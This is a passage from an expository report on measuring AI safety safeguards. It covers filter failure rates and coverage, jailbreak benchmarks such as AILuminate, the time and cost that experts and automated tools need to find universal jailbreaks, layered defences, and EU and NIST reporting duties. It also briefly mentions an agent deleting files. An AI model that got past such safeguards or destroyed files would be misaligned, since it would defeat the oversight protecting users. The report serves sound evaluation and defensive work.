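Even with the same baseline, the filter that does better in a test can do worse in a product. Suppose that 10% of at-risk requests lead to harm without a filter. Filter A fails on 1% of the requests it screens, but it covers only 70% of them because each customer has to switch it on. Filter B fails on 3% and covers 98%. By the earlier coverage formula, Filter B has the lower failure rate in deployment.

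| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate when active | 1% | 3% |
| Coverage | 70% | 98% |
| Harm from unscreened requests | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Harm from screened requests | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Deployed failure rate | 3.7% | 3.1% |

A is three times as good in the laboratory, but B prevents more harm in use. A would prevent more harm than B if A's coverage rose above about 76%, so A is the better choice for a company that can switch it on for everybody. A developer that can't get its customers to switch A on could choose B, or use A where customers have switched it on and B for the rest. If B covers every request that A does, the combination has a deployed failure rate of about 1.7%.

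If unscreened requests were twice as risky, A's deployed rate would be 6.7% and B's 3.3%, so B's lead would grow. To confirm the reversal with live measurements, an operator would need roughly 16,500 at-risk requests for each filter to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 3.7% and 3.1%.

### What has to be the same

A fair comparison requires the same threat, requests, underlying model and number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because a tester can raise an attack success rate just by trying more often. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, found in an earlier benchmark that jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe replies by 19.8 percentage points. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report an increase of 7.57 points. They warn that the smaller increase is not direct evidence of safer models, because the models,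 prompts, attacks and grader had all changed.

Testing every system on the same attacks can still be unfair to one of them. MLCommons normally excludes any model that helped to create its attacks, because the attacks may work unusually well on that model. After running the tests, Maple and colleagues discovered that one attack had used a version of Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the models under test. They kept the result, disclosed the overlap and calculated that removing the attack would not change the model's grade. The same bias arises when a developer adjusts its new filter using a set of attacks, then compares it with a competitor's filter on those same attacks.

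Testers need to check the grader separately on each system because if it makes more errors on one than another, equally safe systems can look different. This matters especially when comparing different kinds of interventions. A filter usually replaces the whole reply with a standard refusal, which is easy to grade, whereas safety training may produce a reply that refuses at first and then gives some of the information. Chouldechova and colleagues add that a grader's errors can depend on the attack. Attacks that append strings of nonsense may provoke confused replies, which some graders mistake for harmful ones.

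A medical treatment with a higher survival rate may not be superior if it has worse side effects, costs more or is harder to obtain. The main side effect of a safety intervention is that it refuses harmless requests. It may also delay replies and take up computing power that the operator could have used for another safeguard. Testers should hold these effects equal between the two interventions, or report them next to the failure rates so that readers can see the trade-off.

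### Comparing filters at the same false-positive rate

Most filters give each message a risk score and block it if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones, so a filter's detection rate depends on its threshold. The table compares two invented filters at three thresholds each.

| False-positive rate | Detection rate, keyword filter | Detection rate, filter built on a language model |
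|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 70% | 50% |
| 1% | 80% | 90% |
| 5% | 85% | 97% |

Suppose one company advertises that the keyword filter catches 70%, measured at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and another advertises that the model-based filter catches 97%, measured at a false-positive rate of 5%. The keyword filter catches more when both are set to a false-positive rate of 0.1%, even though its advertised figure is much lower.

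One solution is to choose a tolerable false-positive rate in advance and compare the filters' detection rates at that rate. The thresholds have to be set using harmless traffic like the product's own, since a filter that rarely blocks recipes may often block questions from nurses. If operators will tolerate different false-positive rates, it is better to publish the whole receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the detection rate at each false-positive rate. A filter whose curve is higher everywhere detects more at every false-positive rate. The curves of the two invented filters cross, so the choice between them depends on how much a wrongful block matters.

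Suppose a million requests include 100 that would lead to harm. The keyword filter, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, would stop 70 of these and block about 1,000 harmless requests. The model-based filter, at a rate of 1%, would stop 90 and block about 10,000. It would therefore block about 450 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stopped. That may be acceptable if the harm is help with a biological weapon, but not if it is a rude joke.

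### How long does an expert need?

For the most dangerous requests, some testers measure how long a skilled attacker needs to get past the safeguards. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes two such tests on leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts looked for a *universal jailbreak*, an attack that works across a range of harmful requests, in this case about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness to break the first system, but more than 7 hours and a new attack to break the second, or about 40 times as much effort.

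Measuring hours of work has a clear advantage over a success rate. The experts found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, so a verdict of "broken" or "not broken" would have been the same for all of them. The hours also give some indication of how many people could mount the attack, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer.

But one search per system is a small sample. If the expert had the same constant chance of success per hour against both systems, one search would last at least 40 times as long as the other in about 5% of such pairs. The evidence for a real difference is stronger than this calculation suggests, because the expert could use a known weakness against the first system but needed a new method for the second. The factor of 40 is very uncertain, and a more precise estimate would require repeated searches by several experts.

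The result also depends on the type of harm. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that jailbreaking the same model took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. The 40-fold improvement could therefore disappear if a tester asked about another subject. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That jailbreak concerned cyberattacks, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is weaker than the earlier system, which took seven hours. The six hours also apply only to the safeguards OpenAI had in place before a later update, and a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version.

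The time to the first failure also doesn't show how often a system fails afterwards. Suppose an expert gets one harmful answer from the first system after an hour and only one more in the following week, while the second system gives none for five hours and then answers everything. The second system scores better on this metric even though its safeguard is worse. The UK institute avoids some of this problem by counting only universal jailbreaks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes plotting the number of harmful requests fulfilled against the hours spent for each expert. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards), so a vague answer counts for less than a complete one.

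Their method also deals with account bans, which would otherwise keep interrupting the experts and make the results erratic. The experts keep their accounts during the main test, but the developer adds hours to their score each time the product would have banned them. A separate team works out how many hours to add by trying to get round the product's identity checks. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer and have not shown that the method works in practice.

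Even a full curve measures difficulty, not harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that more research is needed to relate the difficulty of getting past safeguards to overall risk. Clymer and colleagues try to relate the two by modelling how much time an attacker would be willing to spend and how likely the attempt is to succeed. Few attackers would spend 50 hours on a jailbreak that saves them 10 hours of library research, but almost any determined attacker would if it saved a year. The model's estimates rely partly on expert judgement, so they are less certain than the number of hours a jailbreak takes.

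### The AILuminate gap and grades

AILuminate is MLCommons' family of safety benchmarks. Its jailbreak benchmark sends each system the same harmful requests twice, once in plain words and once inside a jailbreak. The *resilience gap* is the increase in the share of unsafe replies when the jailbreak is used. Maple and colleagues tested eight models with downloadable weights on 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards, and counted the results of 11 attacks. Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points. The table shows three of the hazards.

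| Hazard | Unsafe, plain request | Unsafe, jailbreak | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

The models were about equally unsafe on violent crimes and sexual content under attack, but the gaps between their unsafe shares under attack and on plain requests were at opposite ends of the range for those two hazards. The gap measures how much protection the attack removed, and a model that protects poorly against plain requests has little protection to remove. If an intervention lowers the unsafe share from 10% to 1% on plain requests and from 20% to 15% under attack, the system is safer in both conditions, but its gap grows from 10 points to 14. The gap alone is therefore not a sound basis for choosing between two interventions.

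Three of the eight models had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell why. The models may have failed to understand the disguised request, the grader may have failed to decode the reply, or the models may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. In that last case, they may also refuse harmless requests written in the same style, so Maple and colleagues want readers to consider capability scores as well.

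Some of the hazard figures rest on little data. Eight models each received 24 plain requests per hazard, giving 192 replies, so the 1.56% for violent crimes represents three unsafe replies. For sexual content, the standard error of the plain rate would be about 2.9 points even if all the replies were independent, so the negative gap could be due to chance.

The grader is a larger problem. On replies that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At that false-positive rate, it would have flagged more than a third of the benchmark's replies even if all of them were safe, but it flagged only 18.65% under attack. The labelled replies were evidently not typical, so nobody can use these error rates to correct the published results. Maple and colleagues also say that replies to jailbreaks are harder to grade. If the grader's false-positive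 rate was eight or nine points higher under attack, that could account for the entire average gap.

MLCommons grades each system by dividing its share of unsafe replies by that of a fixed reference system. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", from 1.5 up to 3 "Fair", and anything higher "Poor". Only "Excellent" has an absolute standard, which is at most 0.1% unsafe replies. Dividing by a reference helps to cancel grader errors that affect all systems equally, but not errors that differ between systems.

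A relative grade also doesn't show how often a system gives unsafe replies. A system with 8% unsafe replies would be graded "Very Good" against a reference with 20% and "Fair" against one with 4%. Buyers can use the grades to rank systems from the same release, but they need the percentage of unsafe replies to judge whether any of them is safe enough. To measure the effect of an intervention, a developer would have to run the benchmark on the same model with and without it.

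### Paired tests and replayed traffic

Sending the same requests through both interventions is fairer and has a statistical advantage. Suppose one filter fails on 40 of 1,000 at-risk requests and another on 25. If the testers used different requests for each filter, the difference of 1.5 percentage points would have a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 3.1, so chance could explain it.

Now suppose that both filters faced the same 1,000 requests and that both failed on 20 of them. The first filter then failed alone on 20 others and the second failed alone on 5. Only these 25 requests distinguish the filters. If the filters were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur by chance less than once in 200 tests. The interval for the difference narrows to between 0.5 and 2.5 percentage points. The two totals don't show how many failures the filters had in common, which is another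 reason to keep the result for every request.

A paired test on requests written by experts still provides little evidence about ordinary use. An operator can get better evidence by replaying recorded conversations with each intervention, as OpenAI did to forecast the behaviour of new models. The replay contains the product's real mix of easy and hard requests and puts no user at risk. But the recorded users can't react to the new replies, so a replay of single replies would miss differences in what users do next. For example, a user may rephrase a request five times after a filter blocks it, but give up after a polite partial answer from a safety-trained model.

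### Randomised rollouts

An operator can account for users' reactions by offering an intervention, such as a filter, to a randomly chosen half of its business customers and comparing the harm in the two halves. The comparison should count every customer in their assigned half, whether or not the filter was active. Medical researchers call this *intention-to-treat analysis*.

A fair comparison has to keep customers who never switched the filter on in the group that received it. The table shows why, using invented figures for a filter that removes 90% of the harm wherever it runs. Careful customers send 70% of the at-risk requests and switch the filter on when they get the offer. Careless customers send the other 30% and ignore the offer.

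| Customers | Share of at-risk requests | Harm in the half without the offer | Harm in the half with the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Careless | 30% | 17% | 17% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 5.6% |

The offer reduced harm from 10% to 5.6%, or by 44%, when customers are compared by whether they were assigned to receive it. Within the half that received the offer, harm was 0.7% among customers with an active filter and 17% among those without one. An analyst who compared these two groups would credit the filter with a 96% reduction, but part of the difference arises because the customers with an active filter were already more careful.

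The 44% is the effect of offering the filter, including the incomplete coverage, and is the figure the developer needs when deciding whether to offer the filter to everyone. Dividing the 4.4-point difference by the 70% coverage gives an effect of 6.3 points when the filter is active, which matches the fall from 7% to 0.7% among careful customers. This calculation is valid only if the offer has no other effect, such as reminding careless customers to check their other settings, and if nobody in the half without the offer gets the filter some other way.

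Random assignment should be by customer or user, not by single request. Otherwise a user whose request the filter blocks could resend it and get through. Attackers can still distort the comparison by opening a new account in the other half, which would raise the harm there and make the filter look better than it is.

When the potential harms are severe, the operator can compare a new safeguard with the existing one, since it would be wrong to leave half of the users unprotected for an experiment. If the operator can't give all customers a safeguard at once, it can randomize the order in which they get it and compare those who have it with those who are still waiting.

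### When interventions work in layers

Most products use several interventions together, so developers often need to decide which one to add. If one filter misses 10% of harmful replies and a second also misses 10%, only 1% will get past both if their failures are independent, but the share could be higher or lower if they are not.

Suppose that 5% of harmful replies are in a language that neither filter understands. Both filters miss all of these. Each also misses about 5.3% of the other replies, independently, which brings its total to 10%. The share that gets past both is then 5% plus about 0.3%, or 5.3%, more than five times the result of the multiplication. The correct formula is

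rate at which both fail = rate at which the first fails × rate at which the second fails when the first has failed.

In this example, the second filter misses only 10% of harmful replies overall, but 53% of those that the first has missed. A weaker filter that misses 20% overall could be a better addition if it understands the language and fails independently of the first, because it would reduce the joint failure rate to 2%. A developer who ranked the candidates by their separate failure rates would choose the wrong one. The joint rate can also be lower than the product of the separate rates if the developer designs the second layer specifically for what the first one misses.

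A universal jailbreak is an extreme case of correlated failure, since one method gets past every layer on most requests. The jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on all the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI's safety document for the next model, argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that the company's safeguards place barriers along the whole chain. This argument is sound if an attacker has to defeat each barrier separately, but the barriers give less protection than their number suggests if one trick defeats several of them.

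### One headline figure or several?

The measures in this section often disagree, so many evaluators reject a single score. The UK AI Security Institute says it does not aim to compare specific models or developers, and it found that progress on safeguards looks rapid or very muted depending on the system and the type of misuse. Maple and colleagues publish the plain rate, the rate under attack, the gap and the grade together. Any single score also depends on a value judgment, such as how many wrongful blocks are worth one prevented harm, and users would disagree about the answer.

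FAR.AI argues for a common metric in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Developers usually describe their safeguards in their own terms and compare a model with their own previous one, so outsiders can't tell whose safeguards are stronger. FAR.AI therefore ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated what it would cost an attacker using FAR.AI's tools to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every area, and jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

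A difference of more than a hundredfold is useful to a government buying a chatbot, but it would be hard to work out from four system cards. OpenAI reports that its automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used more than 700,000 GPU hours. Readers can't convert that figure into the UK institute's expert hours or FAR.AI's dollars.

The dollar figure has the weaknesses of the measures it replaces. It assumes an attacker with little skill, but FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. It leaves out wrongful refusals, so a developer could improve its figure by blocking more harmless chemistry questions. It also covers only one threat and leaves out failures that involve no attacker, such as an agent deleting files.

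These weaknesses matter less if buyers treat the figure as a minimum standard, as FAR.AI recommends. A model that anyone can break for $58 fails regardless of its other results, but one that resists a $14,000 search still needs further evaluation. To choose between two models or filters that both meet the standard, a buyer also needs their failure rates at the same false-positive rate and the coverage each would have in the buyer's own product.

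## What should a report on an intervention contain?

A buyer can compare two filters only if both developers report failure rates, false-positive rates and coverage in the same way. The main European and US guidance explains in some detail how to run and describe tests, but it doesn't oblige developers to publish how often a safeguard fails in real use.

### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models because these models pose *systemic risk*, the risk of large-scale harm, for example from help with biological weapons. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and adds that xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. The experts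 who led the drafting of that chapter say in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what these companies have to report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the rules. Before releasing a model, a company has to write a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable, gives the relevant test results and describes the safeguards and their limitations. The table compares these duties with four items a reader needs to interpret a failure rate.

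| Item | What the company must do | What it may still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | Describe its tests and how it scored them | The number of at-risk requests in real use |
| Confidence interval | Test rigorously; adequate samples and significance tests are examples of how to show this | An interval for any particular rate |
| Deployed rate | Monitor the model after release | A failure rate from live traffic |
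| Check of a forecast | Update the report if the risk assessment seems materially inaccurate | A comparison of the forecast with the later rate |

The code almost requires companies to report coverage. Companies must allow a safety margin in case someone gets round a safeguard or switches it off, and their tests must take into account how far this has already happened. But a company could meet both requirements with a paragraph that contains no figures. It may also describe its estimate of a risk in words, such as "moderate". In the third draft of the code (European Commission, 2025), the drafters told readers not to expect key performance indicators in the final version and said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

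Companies must also report serious incidents. They have two days after learning of their model's involvement if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and ten days if somebody dies. Like public incident registries, these reports count incidents without recording the amount of use needed to calculate a failure rate.

The public may see much less than the AI Office does. Companies have to publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. For their most capable models, they normally have to send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. Each update would be a good place to add the deployed failure rate, because by then the company will have half a year of traffic.

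### Guidance from NIST and others

In 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published several voluntary documents on AI evaluation. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced one of them, the draft AI 800-2, and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. It recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*. Because its subject is automated benchmarks, the draft doesn't call for a failure rate in deployment or a later check of a forecast.

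NIST's companion document, AI 800-3, shows how to calculate uncertainty with generalised linear mixed models, which can account for some questions being harder than others. In many cases this method gave more precise estimates than current techniques. NIST demonstrated it on 22 AI models and three benchmarks of ability, where wrong answers are much more common than the failures of a good filter. Testers of safeguards would therefore first have to check how well the method works with very few failures.

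NIST's document on live use, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, is the least useful for writing a report. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers to find out what makes monitoring difficult. They concluded that best practices, validated methods and even a common terminology were only beginning to emerge. It was still unclear who should monitor a system and how often. Experts at the workshops repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. An operator can use the document to plan its monitoring, but it doesn't prescribe a denominator, an interval or a rate.

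Another NIST draft, AI 200-2, was open for comment until 6 October 2026. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. Tailored tests may fit a product better, but they make products harder to compare unless each organisation reports its test conditions in full. The July 2026 best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes (NAAIMES, 2026) does not solve this problem, because it excludes both safeguard testing and the interpretation of results.

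Two voluntary documents from 2025 come closer. The UK AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating misuse safeguards ask developers to state what a safeguard has to achieve, collect evidence that it does so and plan further checks after release, but they do not specify a failure rate to report. STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks for the number of test runs and a measure of uncertainty. But it covers what a model can do, so a developer could follow it completely without reporting how often a safeguard fails.

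### What developers publish now

Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported how a change to their products affected conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic's figures come from its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and show the effect of the claude.ai system prompt. OpenAI's are about a year older and show the effect of an update to GPT-5.

| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
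| Failure | An inappropriate response in a long conversation | A reply that does not fully comply with the company's guidelines |
| Test cases | Conversations with simulated users | More than 1,000 difficult conversations |
| Failure rate before the change | 40% (±14 points) | 23% |
| Failure rate after the change | 6% (±7 points) | 9% |
| Live traffic | No rate, since the users were simulated | A fall of 65%, with no starting rate |

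Anthropic's margins of error are wide but narrow enough to show that the system prompt made a large difference. OpenAI went further and measured the change in live traffic. Neither set of figures includes coverage, which for Anthropic would be the share of conversations about self-harm that take place with the claude.ai prompt instead of in other companies' products.

Other publications contain some of the missing items. OpenAI froze its forecasts for GPT-5.4 and compared them with the rates it measured after release, but the forecasts were about the model's behaviour, not the effect of a filter. Uber reported both wrongful blocks and misses for its filter in production, but left out the sample size and dates.

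### A one-page reporting table

The table below lists these items and fills them in for the hypothetical filter. The list combines items from the sources, and no standards body has adopted it. Much of it applies the evaluation contract that Lin and colleagues proposed for data from deployed systems. The invented entries cover four weeks in which the chatbot received four million requests, 4,000 of them at risk.

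| Item | Entry for the hypothetical filter |
|---|---|
| Failure definition | A reply that breaks the developer's written harm policy reaches the user |
| Exposure | At-risk requests: 1,000 in the test and 4,000 in live use |
| Conditions | Test: a random sample of recorded at-risk requests, each sent once, with the filter on and correctly configured. Live: all customers and all settings |
| Coverage | 2,800 of 4,000 at-risk requests, or 70% |
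| Ideal failure rate | 10 of 1,000, or 1.0% (0.5% to 1.8%) |
| Deployed failure rate, 1–28 June 2026 | 148 of 4,000, or 3.7% (3.1% to 4.3%) |
| Forecast of the deployed rate | 2.8%, frozen on 20 May 2026 and assuming 80% coverage |
| Type of interval | 95% Clopper–Pearson, treating requests as independent |
| Grader accuracy | Reviewers caught 98 of 100 known failures and wrongly flagged 1 of 900 harmless replies |
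| Wrongly refused requests | 20 of 10,000 harmless requests that the filter screened, or 0.2% (0.1% to 0.3%) |
| Comparison baseline | The same 1,000 test requests with the filter off: 100 failures, or 10% (8.2% to 12.0%) |
| Who measured | The developer; an outside auditor regraded 400 live replies drawn from the full logs |

A reader can use these entries to work out what to fix. Of the 148 failures in live use, 120 came from the 1,200 requests that the filter did not screen. The failure rate was 1.3 times the forecast of 2.8%. Coverage explains the whole error, because the rate would have matched the forecast if the filter had screened 80% of requests.

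The row on wrongly refused requests shows how the filter affects users who make harmless requests. If it also screens 70% of harmless requests, then in every million requests it wrongly blocks about 1,400 and prevents 63 harmful replies, or about 22 wrongful blocks for each harmful reply prevented.

Grader accuracy matters more for the ideal rate than for the deployed rate. Correcting for the reviewers' measured errors leaves the deployed rate at 3.7% and lowers the ideal rate from 1.0% to 0.9%. But the reviewers' false-positive rate was measured from one false flag among 900 harmless replies, and the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%. In that case, the corrected deployed rate would be about 3.2% and the ideal rate about 0.4%. To claim a very low ideal rate, a developer therefore has to check its graders on many more harmless replies.

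The intervals could also be too narrow. If a few users sent many of the requests that failed, the 4,000 live requests might carry only as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The interval for the deployed rate would then widen to between 2.6% and 5.1%. The developer can deal with this by clustering the results by user and stating how many users there were.

Each page covers one intervention and one kind of harm. If a developer combined swearing and help with weapons in a single rate, that rate would mostly reflect swearing, which is much more common.

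### Objections to publishing failure rates

Publishing failure rates could help attackers. An overall rate gives them little they couldn't learn from a few hundred attempts, but a breakdown by language or topic could show them where the intervention is weakest. Developers can therefore publish the overall rate and send the breakdown to a regulator. Under the EU code, the AI Office already receives the Model Report without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires, while the company may remove details from the public summary if publishing them would make a safeguard less effective.

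For the most severe harms, a developer may be right to withhold even the overall failure rate until it has fixed the problem, since people might be more willing to try an attack if they knew it often worked. But a developer could also use this as an excuse to hide an embarrassing figure, so the regulator should see both the figure and the reason for withholding it.

A failure rate doesn't reveal what anybody wrote, so developers who also object that traffic data are private can publish the rate and withhold the conversations. For its work on forecasting, OpenAI removed identifying information automatically before the analysis, used only conversations from people who allowed their data to improve its models, and reported only aggregate findings. Such protections can make the sample less representative, so the conditions row should state whom the sample excludes. A company that regards its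 total traffic as a trade secret can leave out the total and publish the number of at-risk requests it sampled.

Developers who must report a failure rate have an incentive to make it look low. Suppose the developer in the example also counted 4,000 mildly sensitive requests that never lead to harm as at-risk. The deployed rate would fall from 3.7% to 1.85% without any change to the filter. The developer could also lower the rate by narrowing its definition of failure, or by blocking so many requests that hardly anything harmful gets through. The reporting table makes these tricks easier to spot because it includes the definition, the exposure and the wrongful refusals. To prevent them, the developer also has to commit to a rule for identifying at-risk requests before it measures anything, and let an auditor inspect some of the requests it counted.

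Developers would be more tempted to choose a denominator that lowers their failure rate if regulators set a maximum rate instead of only requiring developers to report one. But a reporting requirement also creates some pressure to cheat, because buyers will prefer low rates even without a legal limit.

Small developers may have too little traffic to measure a low rate. A company that sees 50 at-risk requests a month and finds no failures can claim only that its failure rate is below about 6%. After a year without failures, the bound would be about 0.5%, if the product and its users had stayed much the same. Such a wide bound is still worth publishing because it shows buyers how little evidence there is. If many small companies use the same filter, its supplier could pool their results, although the pooled rate might hide one customer's bad configuration. Under the EU code, small and medium-sized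 companies may include less detail in their Model Reports, but a table like this takes far less work than a full report.

### What outside auditors can verify

How much of the reporting table an auditor can check depends on the access that the developer grants.

| Access | What the auditor can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Failures and wrongful refusals on the auditor's own test requests | Coverage and the deployed rate |
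| The model without its safeguards | The comparison baseline | Coverage and the deployed rate |
| Conversations chosen by the developer | Whether the grading was correct | Whether the choice was fair |
| Full traffic logs and records of when the filter was on | Coverage, sampling and the deployed rate | Harm that happened outside the product |

The EU code gives auditors useful rights up to the second row. After release, companies normally have to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they usually can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Companies must also have outside evaluators test a model before release, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The code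 considers 20 business days enough for most tests. None of these provisions gives outside evaluators access to user traffic, so evaluators can't use them to check the deployed rate.

The AI Office receives at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These help it understand the test, but they can't confirm a low failure rate. If a filter fails on 1% of requests, five random examples have a 95% chance of containing no failures. The office may ask for more, but it would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

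California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but it does not require an audit. A developer could truthfully disclose that outsiders tested its model for two weeks without telling readers whether anyone had checked the filter's coverage. The last row of the reporting table should therefore state the auditor's name, which figures the auditor checked, and what access the auditor had.
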